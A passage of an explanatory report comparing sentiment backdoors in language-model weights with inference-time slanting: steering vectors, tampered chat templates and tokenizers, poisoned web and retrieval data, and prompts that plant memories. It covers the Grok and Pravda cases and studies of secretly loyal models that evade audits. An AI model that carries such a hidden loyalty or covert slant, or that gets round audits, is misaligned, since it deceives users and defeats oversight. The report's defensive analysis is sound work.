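v = average activation for favourable texts − average activation for hostile texts

h_steered = h + c · v

Real activations are long lists of numbers (1,600 at each position in the largest GPT-2), but an invented example with two numbers shows the calculation. Suppose favourable texts give an average activation of (3, 1) and hostile ones (1, 2). The steering vector is then (3 − 1, 1 − 2) = (2, −1). If a neutral question about a company gives (2, 2), steering with a strength of 0.5 changes this to

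(2, 2) + 0.5 · (2, −1) = (3, 1.5)

which is closer to the favourable average. The later layers continue from these numbers, making favourable words more likely. Reversing the sign of c would push the answer towards hostility.

With a strength of 5, the same calculation gives (12, −3). If ordinary text only produces numbers between 0 and 4, the later layers have never processed anything like this, and the output may stop making sense. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) found this trade-off in summaries. Sentiment vectors controlled sentiment effectively, but high strengths made the summaries less coherent and less faithful to the source. Favourable steering occasionally added made-up happy events, and unfavourable steering added made-up bad ones. Larger models responded more strongly to steering and lost less quality.

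The same study found that steering worked well for broad properties such as sentiment but could not replace a prompt when the instructions were complex. Combining the two looked most promising. A sentiment vector affects every answer while it is active, so to slant only the answers about one company, the operator would need an extra step that adds the vector only when that company comes up.

Steering requires access to the model's activations at every step of generating text. That limits it to the operator, anyone who runs an open model, and an intruder who can tamper with the software that runs the model. If they stop adding the vector, the next answer is normal. The weights don't change, so inspecting them would not reveal the steering. An auditor could run the original model separately and compare its answers, but only if the operator discloses which model it is and the weights are available.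 The operator could also build the vector permanently into that layer, but this would change the model.

### Rewording the input

An attacker without access to the activations may get a similar effect by changing the wording of the input. In adversarial rewording, the attacker searches for small changes or additions to a text that push the model towards a chosen output. Unlike a prompt injection, the altered text does not need to contain an instruction that a person would recognise.

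*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) connects this with activation steering. Its method searches for text that, when added to the end of a prompt, produces nearly the same activations as a steering vector. For a vector that makes a model answer in German, the added text reproduced the effect almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models. An attacker needs access to a model's internals to find the text, but not to use it. The method worked better for some behaviours than others, and the study did not test sentiment, so a favourable or hostile tone might be harder to reproduce.

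The effect depends on the exact wording of the input, so the attacker must control at least part of it. If someone types their own question about a politician, the attacker's wording is absent and the model answers normally. A press office could reword a statement that it expects journalists to summarise with a chatbot, and the maker of an app could alter requests before passing them on. Retrieval poisoning works in much the same way, except that the added texts mainly target the retriever and the attacker controls them through the documents.

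Removing the altered words ends the effect. Paraphrasing the input could remove them without anyone having to find them, and should work best against strings that depend on exact tokens. But *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* includes a step that rewrites the added text to make it readable, which would make it harder to spot and perhaps more likely to survive a paraphrase.

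## How do the two kinds of manipulation differ in practice?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue in *Spinning Language Models* that a backdoor makes sense only if the attacker doesn't control the text the model will read. An attacker who controls that text can add the slant at inference time and has no need to tamper with training. For example, a carmaker might want favourable summaries of news about itself. If it runs the summarising service, it can put an instruction in the prompt. If someone else runs the service and journalists write the articles, the carmaker may be unable to add anything to the text. A backdoor in the service's model, triggered by the carmaker's name, would still slant the summaries, including those of future articles.

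The argument covers what an attacker needs but not concealment. An operator who controls every prompt may still prefer a backdoor because it is harder to discover than an instruction. Control of the input can also be partial, since someone who plants documents in a collection supplies part of the text for some questions and none for others.

### Six points of comparison

| | Backdoor in the weights | Manipulation at inference time |
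|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control, and when | Training data, training code or the weights, before users receive the model | The prompt, a document the model reads or the software that runs it, at the time of the answer |
| Who is affected | Anyone who raises the subject with any copy of the model | Users of one service, or people whose questions bring up the planted text |
| How long it lasts | As long as people use the weights, unless further training weakens it | Until someone removes the text or adjustment, including saved copies |
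| What evidence it leaves, and where | Altered weights, and poisoned examples if the developer kept the data | Readable text in prompts, logs or documents; for steering, a vector in the software |
| Which defence applies | Filtering the data, testing the model, retraining it, checking its words against another model | Reviewing prompts, filtering documents, ranking instructions by source, inspecting the software |
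| What repair costs | From minutes of retraining, with uncertain results, to a new training run | Usually one deletion, once someone has found the cause |

An attacker who plants a backdoor has to do so before training ends and can rarely correct it later. If a scandal makes praise of the carmaker look absurd, the model will go on praising it. An operator who used a hidden instruction instead could rewrite it the same day. Someone who plants documents for the model to retrieve doesn't need access to the service, but those documents have to keep outranking whatever other people publish on the subject.

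A backdoor can reach users of products whose makers don't know of the attacker. A hidden system prompt affects only one service, though a popular service may have more users than most open models. Yan and colleagues consider VPI especially harmful because its victims are ordinary users, unlike attacks in which a user deliberately misuses the model. This contrast is fair, but hidden system prompts and planted documents also affect ordinary users.

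Manipulation at inference time can last a long time. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) treats an altered system prompt as a persistent attack because the same text goes into request after request. The altered prompt could remain for years if nobody checks it, while a backdoor could disappear sooner if the developer happens to replace the model. The difference is that an operator can end the prompt's effect without changing models.

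When a hidden instruction manipulates a model at inference time, its purpose is often written in plain language that anyone with access to the logs can read. A training-time backdoor is stored in the model's weights, which contain no readable text. Users of a website normally see neither the instruction nor the weights, so the two kinds of manipulation may look identical to them.

Most defences work against only one kind of manipulation. Filtering the training data doesn't stop manipulation through a system prompt, and a backdoor in the weights remains after a planted document is deleted. An instruction to avoid bias could in principle work against both. Yan and colleagues added one to requests and found that it had almost no effect on the slant in backdoored Alpaca models. In their backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reduced the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 29% to 12%, compared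 with 0.5% for a clean model. The newer model evidently followed the instruction better, but more than a third of the added negativity remained.

The work needed to remove a slant depends on when it entered the model. A developer who finds poisoned instruction data can repeat instruction tuning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, warn that poison in pre-training data may require training the model from scratch. Even after retraining, the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Those users may find it easier to switch to another model than to repair the old one, although they would have to redo any adaptation they had made.

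### The same instruction in the prompt and in the weights

Yan and colleagues tested the same slanting instruction openly in clean Alpaca's prompt and as a backdoor, so the two routes can be compared directly. The table shows how many percentage points each route added to the share of answers with the intended sentiment. The last column shows the effect of the open instruction on text-davinci-003, which wrote the poisoned answers.

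| Subject and direction | Alpaca, open instruction | Alpaca, backdoor | text-davinci-003, open instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Biden | +11.0 | +44.5 | +43.5 |
| Against OpenAI | +15.0 | +66.0 | +72.0 |
| Against abortion | +15.5 | +22.0 | +22.5 |
| For Biden | +8.0 | +10.5 | +11.5 |
| For OpenAI | +11.0 | +15.0 | +6.0 |
| For abortion | +26.0 | +37.5 | +43.0 |

In Alpaca, the backdoor had a stronger effect than the prompt in all six cases, but its advantage was large only for criticism of Biden and OpenAI. In the other four, adding one sentence to the prompt achieved about 70% to 75% of the backdoor's effect. Each figure is based on only 200 answers, so the difference between the backdoor and the prompt for praise of Biden could easily be due to chance.

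In every case except praise of OpenAI, the open instruction affected text-davinci-003 about as much as the backdoor affected Alpaca, or more. The clean model was already favourable to OpenAI 91.5% of the time, so the instruction could add little. A backdoor would apparently give little extra slant to an operator whose model follows instructions well.

The two kinds of manipulation also lowered answer quality by similar amounts, so a drop in quality does little to show which one an attacker used.

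The comparison doesn't cover planted documents or activation steering, and its models date from 2022 and 2023. It also tests an instruction included in every request, which an operator can arrange but an outsider usually can't.

### A news service that favours one company

A hypothetical news service publishes automatic summaries that seem to favour one carmaker, Alder, over its rival, Birch. The service runs an open model downloaded from a public platform, gives it a system prompt and lets it look up background articles. To find the source of the slant, an engineer first chooses a fixed set of articles and has the model summarise each one several times, since its wording can vary between runs.

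The engineer then reruns the same weights on the same articles with an empty system prompt and no retrieval. If the slant disappears, something in the prompt or the retrieved documents was necessary for it, and restoring them one at a time should show which. The weights may still contain a backdoor, because the removed text might have included its trigger. If the slant remains, it doesn't depend on the prompt or the documents. It could come from a backdoor, but the articles themselves may favour Alder, the model may have picked up a bias from ordinary training text, or the service's software may be steering the activations. Running the model in freshly installed software from a trusted source would test the last possibility.

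A model can also receive a hidden instruction when the system prompt is empty. Chat models come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into the model's input format. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker changes this program, but not the weights, so that it adds an instruction whenever a chosen phrase appears in the user's message. Across 18 models, triggered attacks reduced average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%, while answers without the trigger showed no measurable decline. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack. Fogel and colleagues tested false answers and planted web links, not sentiment, but a template could add an instruction to praise Alder in the same way. The engineer should therefore examine the complete text that reaches the model, including anything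 the template adds.

Next, the engineer compares the model file's hash with the one the developer published. A hash is a short code calculated from all the data in a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the file since the developer calculated its hash. The model could still have a backdoor from poisoned training data, or one that the developer planted.

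A different hash proves that the files differ, but the difference may be innocent. Developers often release large, precise weights, and other people convert them into smaller files that run on ordinary computers. A converted file can't match the original's hash. GGUF, a common format for such files, stores the weights, template and tokenizer settings together, so a mismatch doesn't show which part changed. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template and comparing it line by line with the official one. This would expose an added instruction, but it would also flag the legitimate changes that many organisations make.

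The engineer can also swap in a clean model and keep the articles, prompt and documents the same. If the new model favours Alder too, the original model's weights are not needed to explain the slant. The cause may be in the shared text, or both models may have inherited the same bias. If the slant disappears, the original model contributed to it, but perhaps only by following a hidden instruction more reliably. Clean Alpaca, for example, followed the instruction against Biden much less often than text-davinci-003 did. An engineer who replaced text-davinci-003 with clean Alpaca would have seen most of the slant disappear and might have blamed the weights, even though the instruction was in the prompt. The swap is therefore most informative after the engineer has emptied the prompt and switched off retrieval.

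Finally, the engineer replaces Alder's name with Birch's throughout the articles. If the summaries stay just as favourable, the tone probably comes from the articles or from a model that is positive about everything. If they become less favourable, something is responding to Alder's name, but it could be a system prompt, a planted document or a backdoor. An unchanged tone doesn't rule these out. "Facebook" produced large changes in a model whose trigger was "Twitter", so a backdoor for Alder might respond to Birch as well, and the articles may still mention Alder's cars or its chief executive. The engineer should therefore try an unrelated company too.

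The last two checks are more useful in combination. Suppose the original model gives favourable summaries 70% of the time with Alder's name and 45% with Birch's, while a clean model gives 50% and 44%. The unexplained preference for Alder is

(70 − 45) − (50 − 44) = 19 percentage points.

The subtraction removes the effect of the articles and the clean model's slight preference for Alder. *Spinning Language Models* uses a similar design. It runs the backdoored model with and without the trigger, and the original model with the trigger.

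A slant is very probably in the weights if it persists after the engineer removes the prompt and documents and runs the model in trusted software with the official template and tokenizer, and if a clean model doesn't show it. The engineer can't tell from these checks whether somebody put it there on purpose, and would need the training data or other evidence about the supplier to establish that.

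### Tampering with the tokenizer

Some attacks combine features of both kinds. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each a number, and the model processes only those numbers. In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) altered the tokenizer's dictionary without changing the model's weights. Their method can swap the numbers of two words, so that the model processes one as if it were the other, or insert an extra token beside a chosen word.

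In one of their examples, a sentence calls Joe Biden one of the most unpopular presidents in American history. The altered tokenizer replaces the number for "unpopular", so a sentiment classifier labels the sentence positive instead of negative. A Chinese translation calls him one of the most popular presidents.

This example is not specific to Biden, because the swap affects the word "unpopular" and not his name. The same tokenizer would presumably reverse the meaning of sentences about unpopular films or tax rises, and someone would soon notice. Inserting a token beside Biden's name limits the effect to him. Huang and colleagues tested sentiment classification, translation and the recognition of names, but not summaries or open-ended answers. They therefore showed that a tampered tokenizer can cause wrong labels and mistranslations, but not that it can slant an answer while keeping it plausible,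 which is harder.

A later attack targets developers who give a model the vocabulary of another model, called the donor. In an example from *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026), a model with a tampered donor vocabulary wrote a good answer about Scottish independence and North Sea oil, then added a tag chosen by the attacker. The tag could also be a brand name, which would advertise the brand without changing what the answer said about it.

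Huang and colleagues call their attack a backdoor, but it doesn't fit the definition used here because nobody trained the behaviour into the model. Like a backdoor, it spreads with the model's files and lasts as long as people use them. But it is as easy to undo as many inference-time manipulations, since the user only has to restore the original tokenizer. In the news service's case, the slant would remain even with an empty prompt, and a hash of the weights alone would match the original. Only a separate check of the tokenizer would reveal the change.

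### Corrupted steering data

An honest operator can also introduce a slant by calculating a steering vector from bad data. Because the vector is a difference between averages, an attacker who replaces a share ε of the text pairs with pairs that show a different behaviour changes it to approximately

v = (1 − ε) · v_intended + ε · v_other

If an attacker replaces 30% of the pairs, the vector contains 70% of the intended change and 30% of the attacker's. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of corruption on three open models in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. Steering mostly worked as intended with up to 10% to 20% corrupted data. Larger shares could weaken it considerably, and coordinated examples could also introduce a second behaviour.

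The tests covered six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth, and none involved sentiment towards a company. A more robust average, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre, often removed most of the damage, but it was less reliable when the two behaviours resembled each other. That could matter for sentiment, because praise for one company may look much like the general friendliness an operator wants.

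The share of bad examples also does not fully measure the risk. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) weakened models' refusals by changing just 4% to 6% of the tokens in a steering dataset. They point out that a certificate can prove that a vector was calculated from the published texts, but not that the texts are clean.

This attack starts the way data poisoning does, but it does not change the model's weights, so retraining the model would not help. The operator needs to find clean examples and recalculate the vector from them.

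### A web page that becomes training data

A planted web page can slant a chatbot's answers when the chatbot looks it up, and it can also slant a later model's answers if a developer collects the page as training data.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often such text would reach a training set if an attacker posted comments on other people's websites. In a sample of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, they found comment sections on 3.4%. They simulated adding comments to these pages, without posting anything on real websites. The software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the later filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed was therefore

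0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts. The real number could be higher, because some sites block automated comments in ways the researchers couldn't see.

It is less certain whether the comments would slant a finished chatbot. The researchers trained models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they favoured. With 0.1% poisoned text, the largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights, gave the higher probability to the sentence favouring the attacker's company in 71.5% of pairs, 19 percentage points more than a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

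Zhang and colleagues had found that planted preferences between products survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The amount of poisoned text doesn't obviously explain the disagreement, since Graf and colleagues used at least as much text about each pair of companies as Zhang and colleagues did. The two groups also used different models and tuning data, and nobody has yet tested which difference matters. Until then, it would be unwise to assume that a slant from web comments will reach the finished chatbot at full strength.

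Developers can also train a model on users' reactions to its answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this feedback to introduce claims that reach all users. Here, too, the attacker acts on a model that is already in use, but training on the feedback changes the model's weights.

### Do attackers need backdoors at all?

Inference-time methods often take fewer resources than a backdoor, so a critic could reasonably conclude that they make backdoors unnecessary. Fogel and colleagues compare four methods and rate only training-time poisoning as clearly resource-intensive for the attacker. Their own attack worked better on models that follow instructions more faithfully, so hidden instructions may become more effective as models improve.

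The main difficulty in poisoning a model is getting access to its training data. A chatbot can easily write 52 slanted answers, but persuading a developer to train on them may be harder. An attacker who already contributes to a training set has that access, but may be unable to change the finished service's prompt.

The best reason to use a backdoor is that it can affect outputs the attacker can't influence at inference time. For example, an outsider who wants to slant a service's summaries of other people's articles can't write the system prompt, and planting documents doesn't help if the service doesn't retrieve any. If the service does use retrieval, planting documents may be easier than inserting a backdoor, and the attacker can adjust them when they don't work.

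Persistence is a weaker reason because it depends on what later developers do. A slant in the weights survives a change of prompt and needs no upkeep. But further training removed most of the effect of model spinning in one experiment, and instruction tuning removed most of the planted company preferences in another.

Openly shared weights make both reach and persistence more valuable, because many products can be built on one poisoned model. By April 2026, the platform Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, according to Fogel and colleagues. However, a tampered template also spreads with these files, and the attacker doesn't have to train anything. The platform's security scans did not flag the poisoned files the researchers uploaded.

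A backdoor in the weights still has an advantage over a tampered template, because users can read a template and replace it without losing the model. The objection therefore applies most to an operator, who can write an instruction, and to a redistributor who doesn't expect anyone to inspect the template. It applies much less to someone who can access only the training data, or to a supplier who expects careful customers.

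## Has either been seen outside the laboratory?

Manipulation at inference time has been seen outside the laboratory in several public cases from 2025 and 2026, but nobody appears to have publicly shown that a model in general use carries a planted sentiment backdoor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that researchers should prioritise models that covertly serve one person or organisation. A confirmed case would have supported that argument, but the paper's examples are models that researchers altered on purpose and one chatbot whose maker says the behaviour was unintended.

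This conclusion is based on published research and press reports, mostly from 2025 and the first half of 2026, not on a systematic search of incident records or tests of the models. A company that found a backdoor also might not announce it.

### Grok and South Africa

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok answered, then discussed attacks on white farmers.

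xAI stated that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever did it had got around the company's review of prompt changes, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

Grok's behaviour fits that account. A backdoor triggered by South Africa would not have activated on a question about baseball, whereas an instruction that accompanies every request can affect any answer. SpaceDaily also reported that Grok told a user its creators had instructed it to address the topic. This is weak support because models often explain their own behaviour wrongly, although a model can at least read and repeat its prompt. The quick repair is weaker evidence than it seems, because xAI could also have reverted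 to older weights within hours.

All the direct evidence about the cause comes from xAI. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that the company did not explain how an unauthorised person got such access. xAI started publishing Grok's system prompts for public review, but the published record was incomplete. When Grok posted antisemitic remarks that July, xAI blamed a prompt containing a line about not being afraid to offend people. Simon Willison, who writes about software, found that the line was missing from the published history. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

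The May incident is therefore best classed as manipulation at inference time by someone inside the company. It was also clumsy. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have noticed, and it might have stayed in place much longer.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). People now call this tactic "LLM grooming".

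In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested how often leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims. They wrote the report for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. According to a copy in the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.6% of responses, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no answer in 18.2%.

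Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025).

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Test | 15 false claims, each in three styles of prompt | 13 questions, each put to every chatbot eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |

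Three of the 13 questions concerned broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. These easier questions can't explain the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five other questions from NewsGuard and collected 160 answers to them. Even if all 21 false answers in the study had come from those five questions, only 13% of the 160 answers would have been false.

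The style of the prompts may explain more. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters. Their own prompts asked for a clear answer, an explanation and a list of sources, which may have made the chatbots more careful. They also accuse NewsGuard of counting some claims as repeated when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. NewsGuard had a separate category for debunked claims, but outsiders can't check how it told repeated claims from debunked ones, because it published neither all its prompts nor its coding rules.

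NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), published that June, found that the chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time. This figure counts non-answers as well as repeated claims, so the equivalent for March is about 52%, not 33%. The apparent improvement is therefore larger than it looks in the headlines, provided the two sets of questions were equally hard.

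### Training data or live search?

Alyukov and colleagues doubt that grooming explains even their 5%. They propose that chatbots fall back on Pravda sites when asked about a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little. Of the 416 answers, 34 cited a Pravda site, and all 34 were responses to the ten questions about narrow claims, not the three broad ones. They argue that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of questions.

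That argument is weaker for training data than for search. Poisoned training data would probably also affect obscure claims most, because there is little clean text to dilute it. The pattern in the citations therefore fits both explanations.

An attacker could also fill a data void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues consider this possibility but think it unlikely here, because the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately instead of concentrating on neglected topics. Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to data voids and others to deliberate attempts at corruption.

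Neither study can easily separate the effects of training from those of retrieval, because both tested finished chatbots, and the four that Alyukov and colleagues used were connected to search engines. A link to a Pravda page suggests the chatbot found the page while answering. An answer with no such link could come from the model's weights or from a page the chatbot read and didn't cite. Sadeghi and Blachez refer to "retrieved data", search results and web crawlers without distinguishing their effects. They also state that the network's 3.6 million articles from 2024 are now incorporated in the outputs of Western systems, but we can't tell from the number published how many any model has learned from or looked up.

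Someone with access to the models could test this by asking the same questions again with search switched off. If a model still repeated a false claim, they could ask an earlier version whose training data predates the claim. If only the later version repeated it, training would be the likely source. An open model with published training data would be better, because researchers could count the Pravda articles in that data.

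Until someone does this, retrieved documents are the better-supported explanation for the answers with links, whether or not the network planned that result. The chatbot used a Pravda link to support a false claim in only four of the 34 answers. About a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which could still give it unearned credibility. Both studies measured false claims and citations, so we can infer little from them about whether the chatbots became friendlier to Russia in general.

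### Positions that the builder trained in

A model's builder can train a political position into it without needing to trick anyone. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls this systematic ideological bias and distinguishes it from backdoors, which can stay dormant during testing. The distinction is less clear when the bias concerns one subject. If a builder trains a model to defend a government whenever someone mentions it, the mechanism may be identical to that of a backdoor with a semantic trigger, and the difference is whether the builder tells people about it.

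Suppose a chatbot consistently praises one country's leader. The praise could be an open policy, a bias inherited from ordinary training text, or a concealed backdoor. An auditor could start with the builder's published rules. If those rules require the model to speak well of the leader, the praise is an open policy, and critics can object to it as one.

If the published rules don't cover this, the auditor could compare the model before and after instruction tuning. Praise present before tuning probably came from the web text, but if it first appears afterward, the auditor would need to examine the tuning data and the instructions given to the people who wrote it. A written order to flatter the leader, or a batch of one-sided answers from a single supplier, would suggest that the slant was planned. But annotators who shared an opinion could produce a similar slant without planning to. An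 outsider without these records can only read the published rules.

The case that Kwon and colleagues cite is hard to classify. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes consulted Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, xAI called this unintended and said it had emerged from the model's knowledge of its origins. If that is right, nobody planted the behavior; the model had learned who made it and treated the owner's opinions as relevant. Deliberate instruction or training could have produced the same answers, and Kwon and colleagues leave open whether anyone intended it.

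Das and colleagues showed that a builder could plant a slant on purpose, but they did not identify one who has.

### Instructions planted in memories

The clearest evidence of outsiders trying to slant chatbots for profit comes from Microsoft (2026). Its security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant instructions favouring those companies in the memories of AI assistants.

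Many websites have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI and opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company in future conversations, for example as a trusted source. The most aggressive requests tried to make the assistant store whole paragraphs of marketing copy.

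The companies were all real businesses, in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Some used free tools whose makers advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Doing this takes hardly any technical skill.

This is prompt injection with a lasting effect. A user can usually open the assistant's settings, read the stored entry and delete it.

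Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how often a planted memory changed a recommendation. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after a biased answer is hypothetical. Microsoft also sells security software and makes one of the assistants, so it has some interest in making the threat look serious and its own protections look effective. The 50 prompts are solid evidence of intent, because they explicitly tell an assistant to remember the company behind them as an authority.

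These companies used the easiest method, and its availability may be one reason no commercial sentiment backdoor has been discovered.

### Secret loyalties

Kwon and colleagues worry about secret loyalties, which are related to sentiment backdoors but more capable. By their definition, a model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally given it a tendency to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to users, operators or auditors. The actor, whom they call the principal, could be a state, a company or one executive.

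Secret loyalties vary in when the model acts on them and what it does. The model may act only when it sees a specific trigger, or it may look for opportunities in every conversation. Its response may be fixed in advance, or it may choose whatever would help the principal most. A backdoor that makes a model flatter a politician is fairly narrow in both respects. A model with a broad loyalty might flatter the politician in one conversation, weaken an opponent's speech in another and insert a flaw into software in a third.

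Kwon and colleagues give several reasons for concern. Militaries, laboratories and software companies increasingly rely on a few models, so controlling one would be worth a great deal. Researchers have already demonstrated many of the necessary steps separately, including cheap poisoning of web data and hidden behaviour that survives safety training. The systems meant to catch a compromised model could be compromised too. Kwon and colleagues cite work by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a harmful-content classifier.

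In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a limited version by training Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme action, such as political violence, when a user held extreme views that would benefit one politician. With other users, or when the action would benefit a different politician, the models were supposed to refuse or behave normally. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the activating views, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

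Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models using five methods, such as asking directly about their loyalties or starting an answer for the model to continue. Every method failed on every model when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew which kind of user activated the behaviour. With the name, the auditor succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked better. A language model that rated how concerning sampled conversations were could pick out poisoned ones, though less precisely as the researchers mixed in more clean data.

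### Doubts about the threat

The model in the experiment was far from one that quietly serves a politician across many tasks. Its loyal behaviour was blatant, and any user it encouraged to commit sabotage could have reported it. Training also used about 60,000 synthetic conversations, whereas a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger reached nearly 100% activation in the same set-up with fewer than 1,000. Kwon and colleagues list the broad form of loyalty as an open question, since nobody has shown that current methods can produce it.

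Another doubt concerns the word "loyalty", which suggests a lasting commitment that a language model may not have. Lamerton and Roger avoid this problem by defining loyalty as an increase in the probability of outputs favouring the principal when the activating condition is present, so the worry does not depend on what, if anything, the model wants.

Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years but argues that they are easier to defend against than goals that emerge by accident. Later training could erase the loyalty an attacker has planted. Different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, so the models could check each other's work. The number of people who could plausibly be the person a model is secretly loyal to is also limited, and Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority names, or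 500 to 2,000 including technical staff with access to training.

Testing a list of names looks feasible based on some of Lamerton and Roger's figures. If each attempt with the right name has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of at least one success. Testing 2,000 names this way would take 60,000 conversations, which a large company could manage. But in the models trained on more diluted poison, the best method succeeded in only about 3% of attempts or not at all. At 3%, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts falls to 60%. A list also helps little against commercial sentiment backdoors, because the subject could be any company or product.

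Banerjee also considers whether training might make a model loyal to the wrong thing, which could expose the attacker. He sees little evidence of this, citing Lamerton and Roger and the Phantom Transfer study, but the results he cites are more mixed. When Lamerton and Roger left out the training examples in which the model refuses, it acted for other politicians in 19% of tests, mostly for those who resembled the intended one. An attacker can evidently prevent most of this, but has to anticipate it.

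### How much does the absence of cases prove?

The lack of confirmed cases is not very reassuring, because auditors probably wouldn't have found a sentiment backdoor in a widely used model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* notes that outside auditors can often only send requests to a model. Existing methods also work poorly when the tester doesn't know which subject the backdoor targets.

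A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let p be the initial probability that a model has a backdoor and d the probability that someone would have found and reported it by now. If nobody has reported one, and there are no false reports, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the initial estimate is a 10% chance that such an attack has happened, and an attack would have had a 90% chance of being reported, the absence of reports lowers the estimate to 1.1%. With only a 5% chance of being reported, the estimate falls to 9.5%, so years without a report would barely change it.

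The same reasoning is no reason to raise the estimate. A lack of reported cases is always slight evidence against a backdoor, even when detection is poor, and the 10% was only an assumption. Some people who warn about secret loyalties expect attackers to wait until AI systems can train their successors. If so, the current lack of reports is even weaker evidence, and their prediction is hard to test until then.

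The known cases are biased towards manipulation that is easy to notice. People noticed Grok because it talked about South Africa under posts about baseball, and Microsoft could find planted memories because the instructions were readable in the links. A backdoor that made a model slightly more negative about one company would produce neither kind of evidence. It would probably be discovered only if someone tested the model on that company by name, found the training data or heard about it from an insider.
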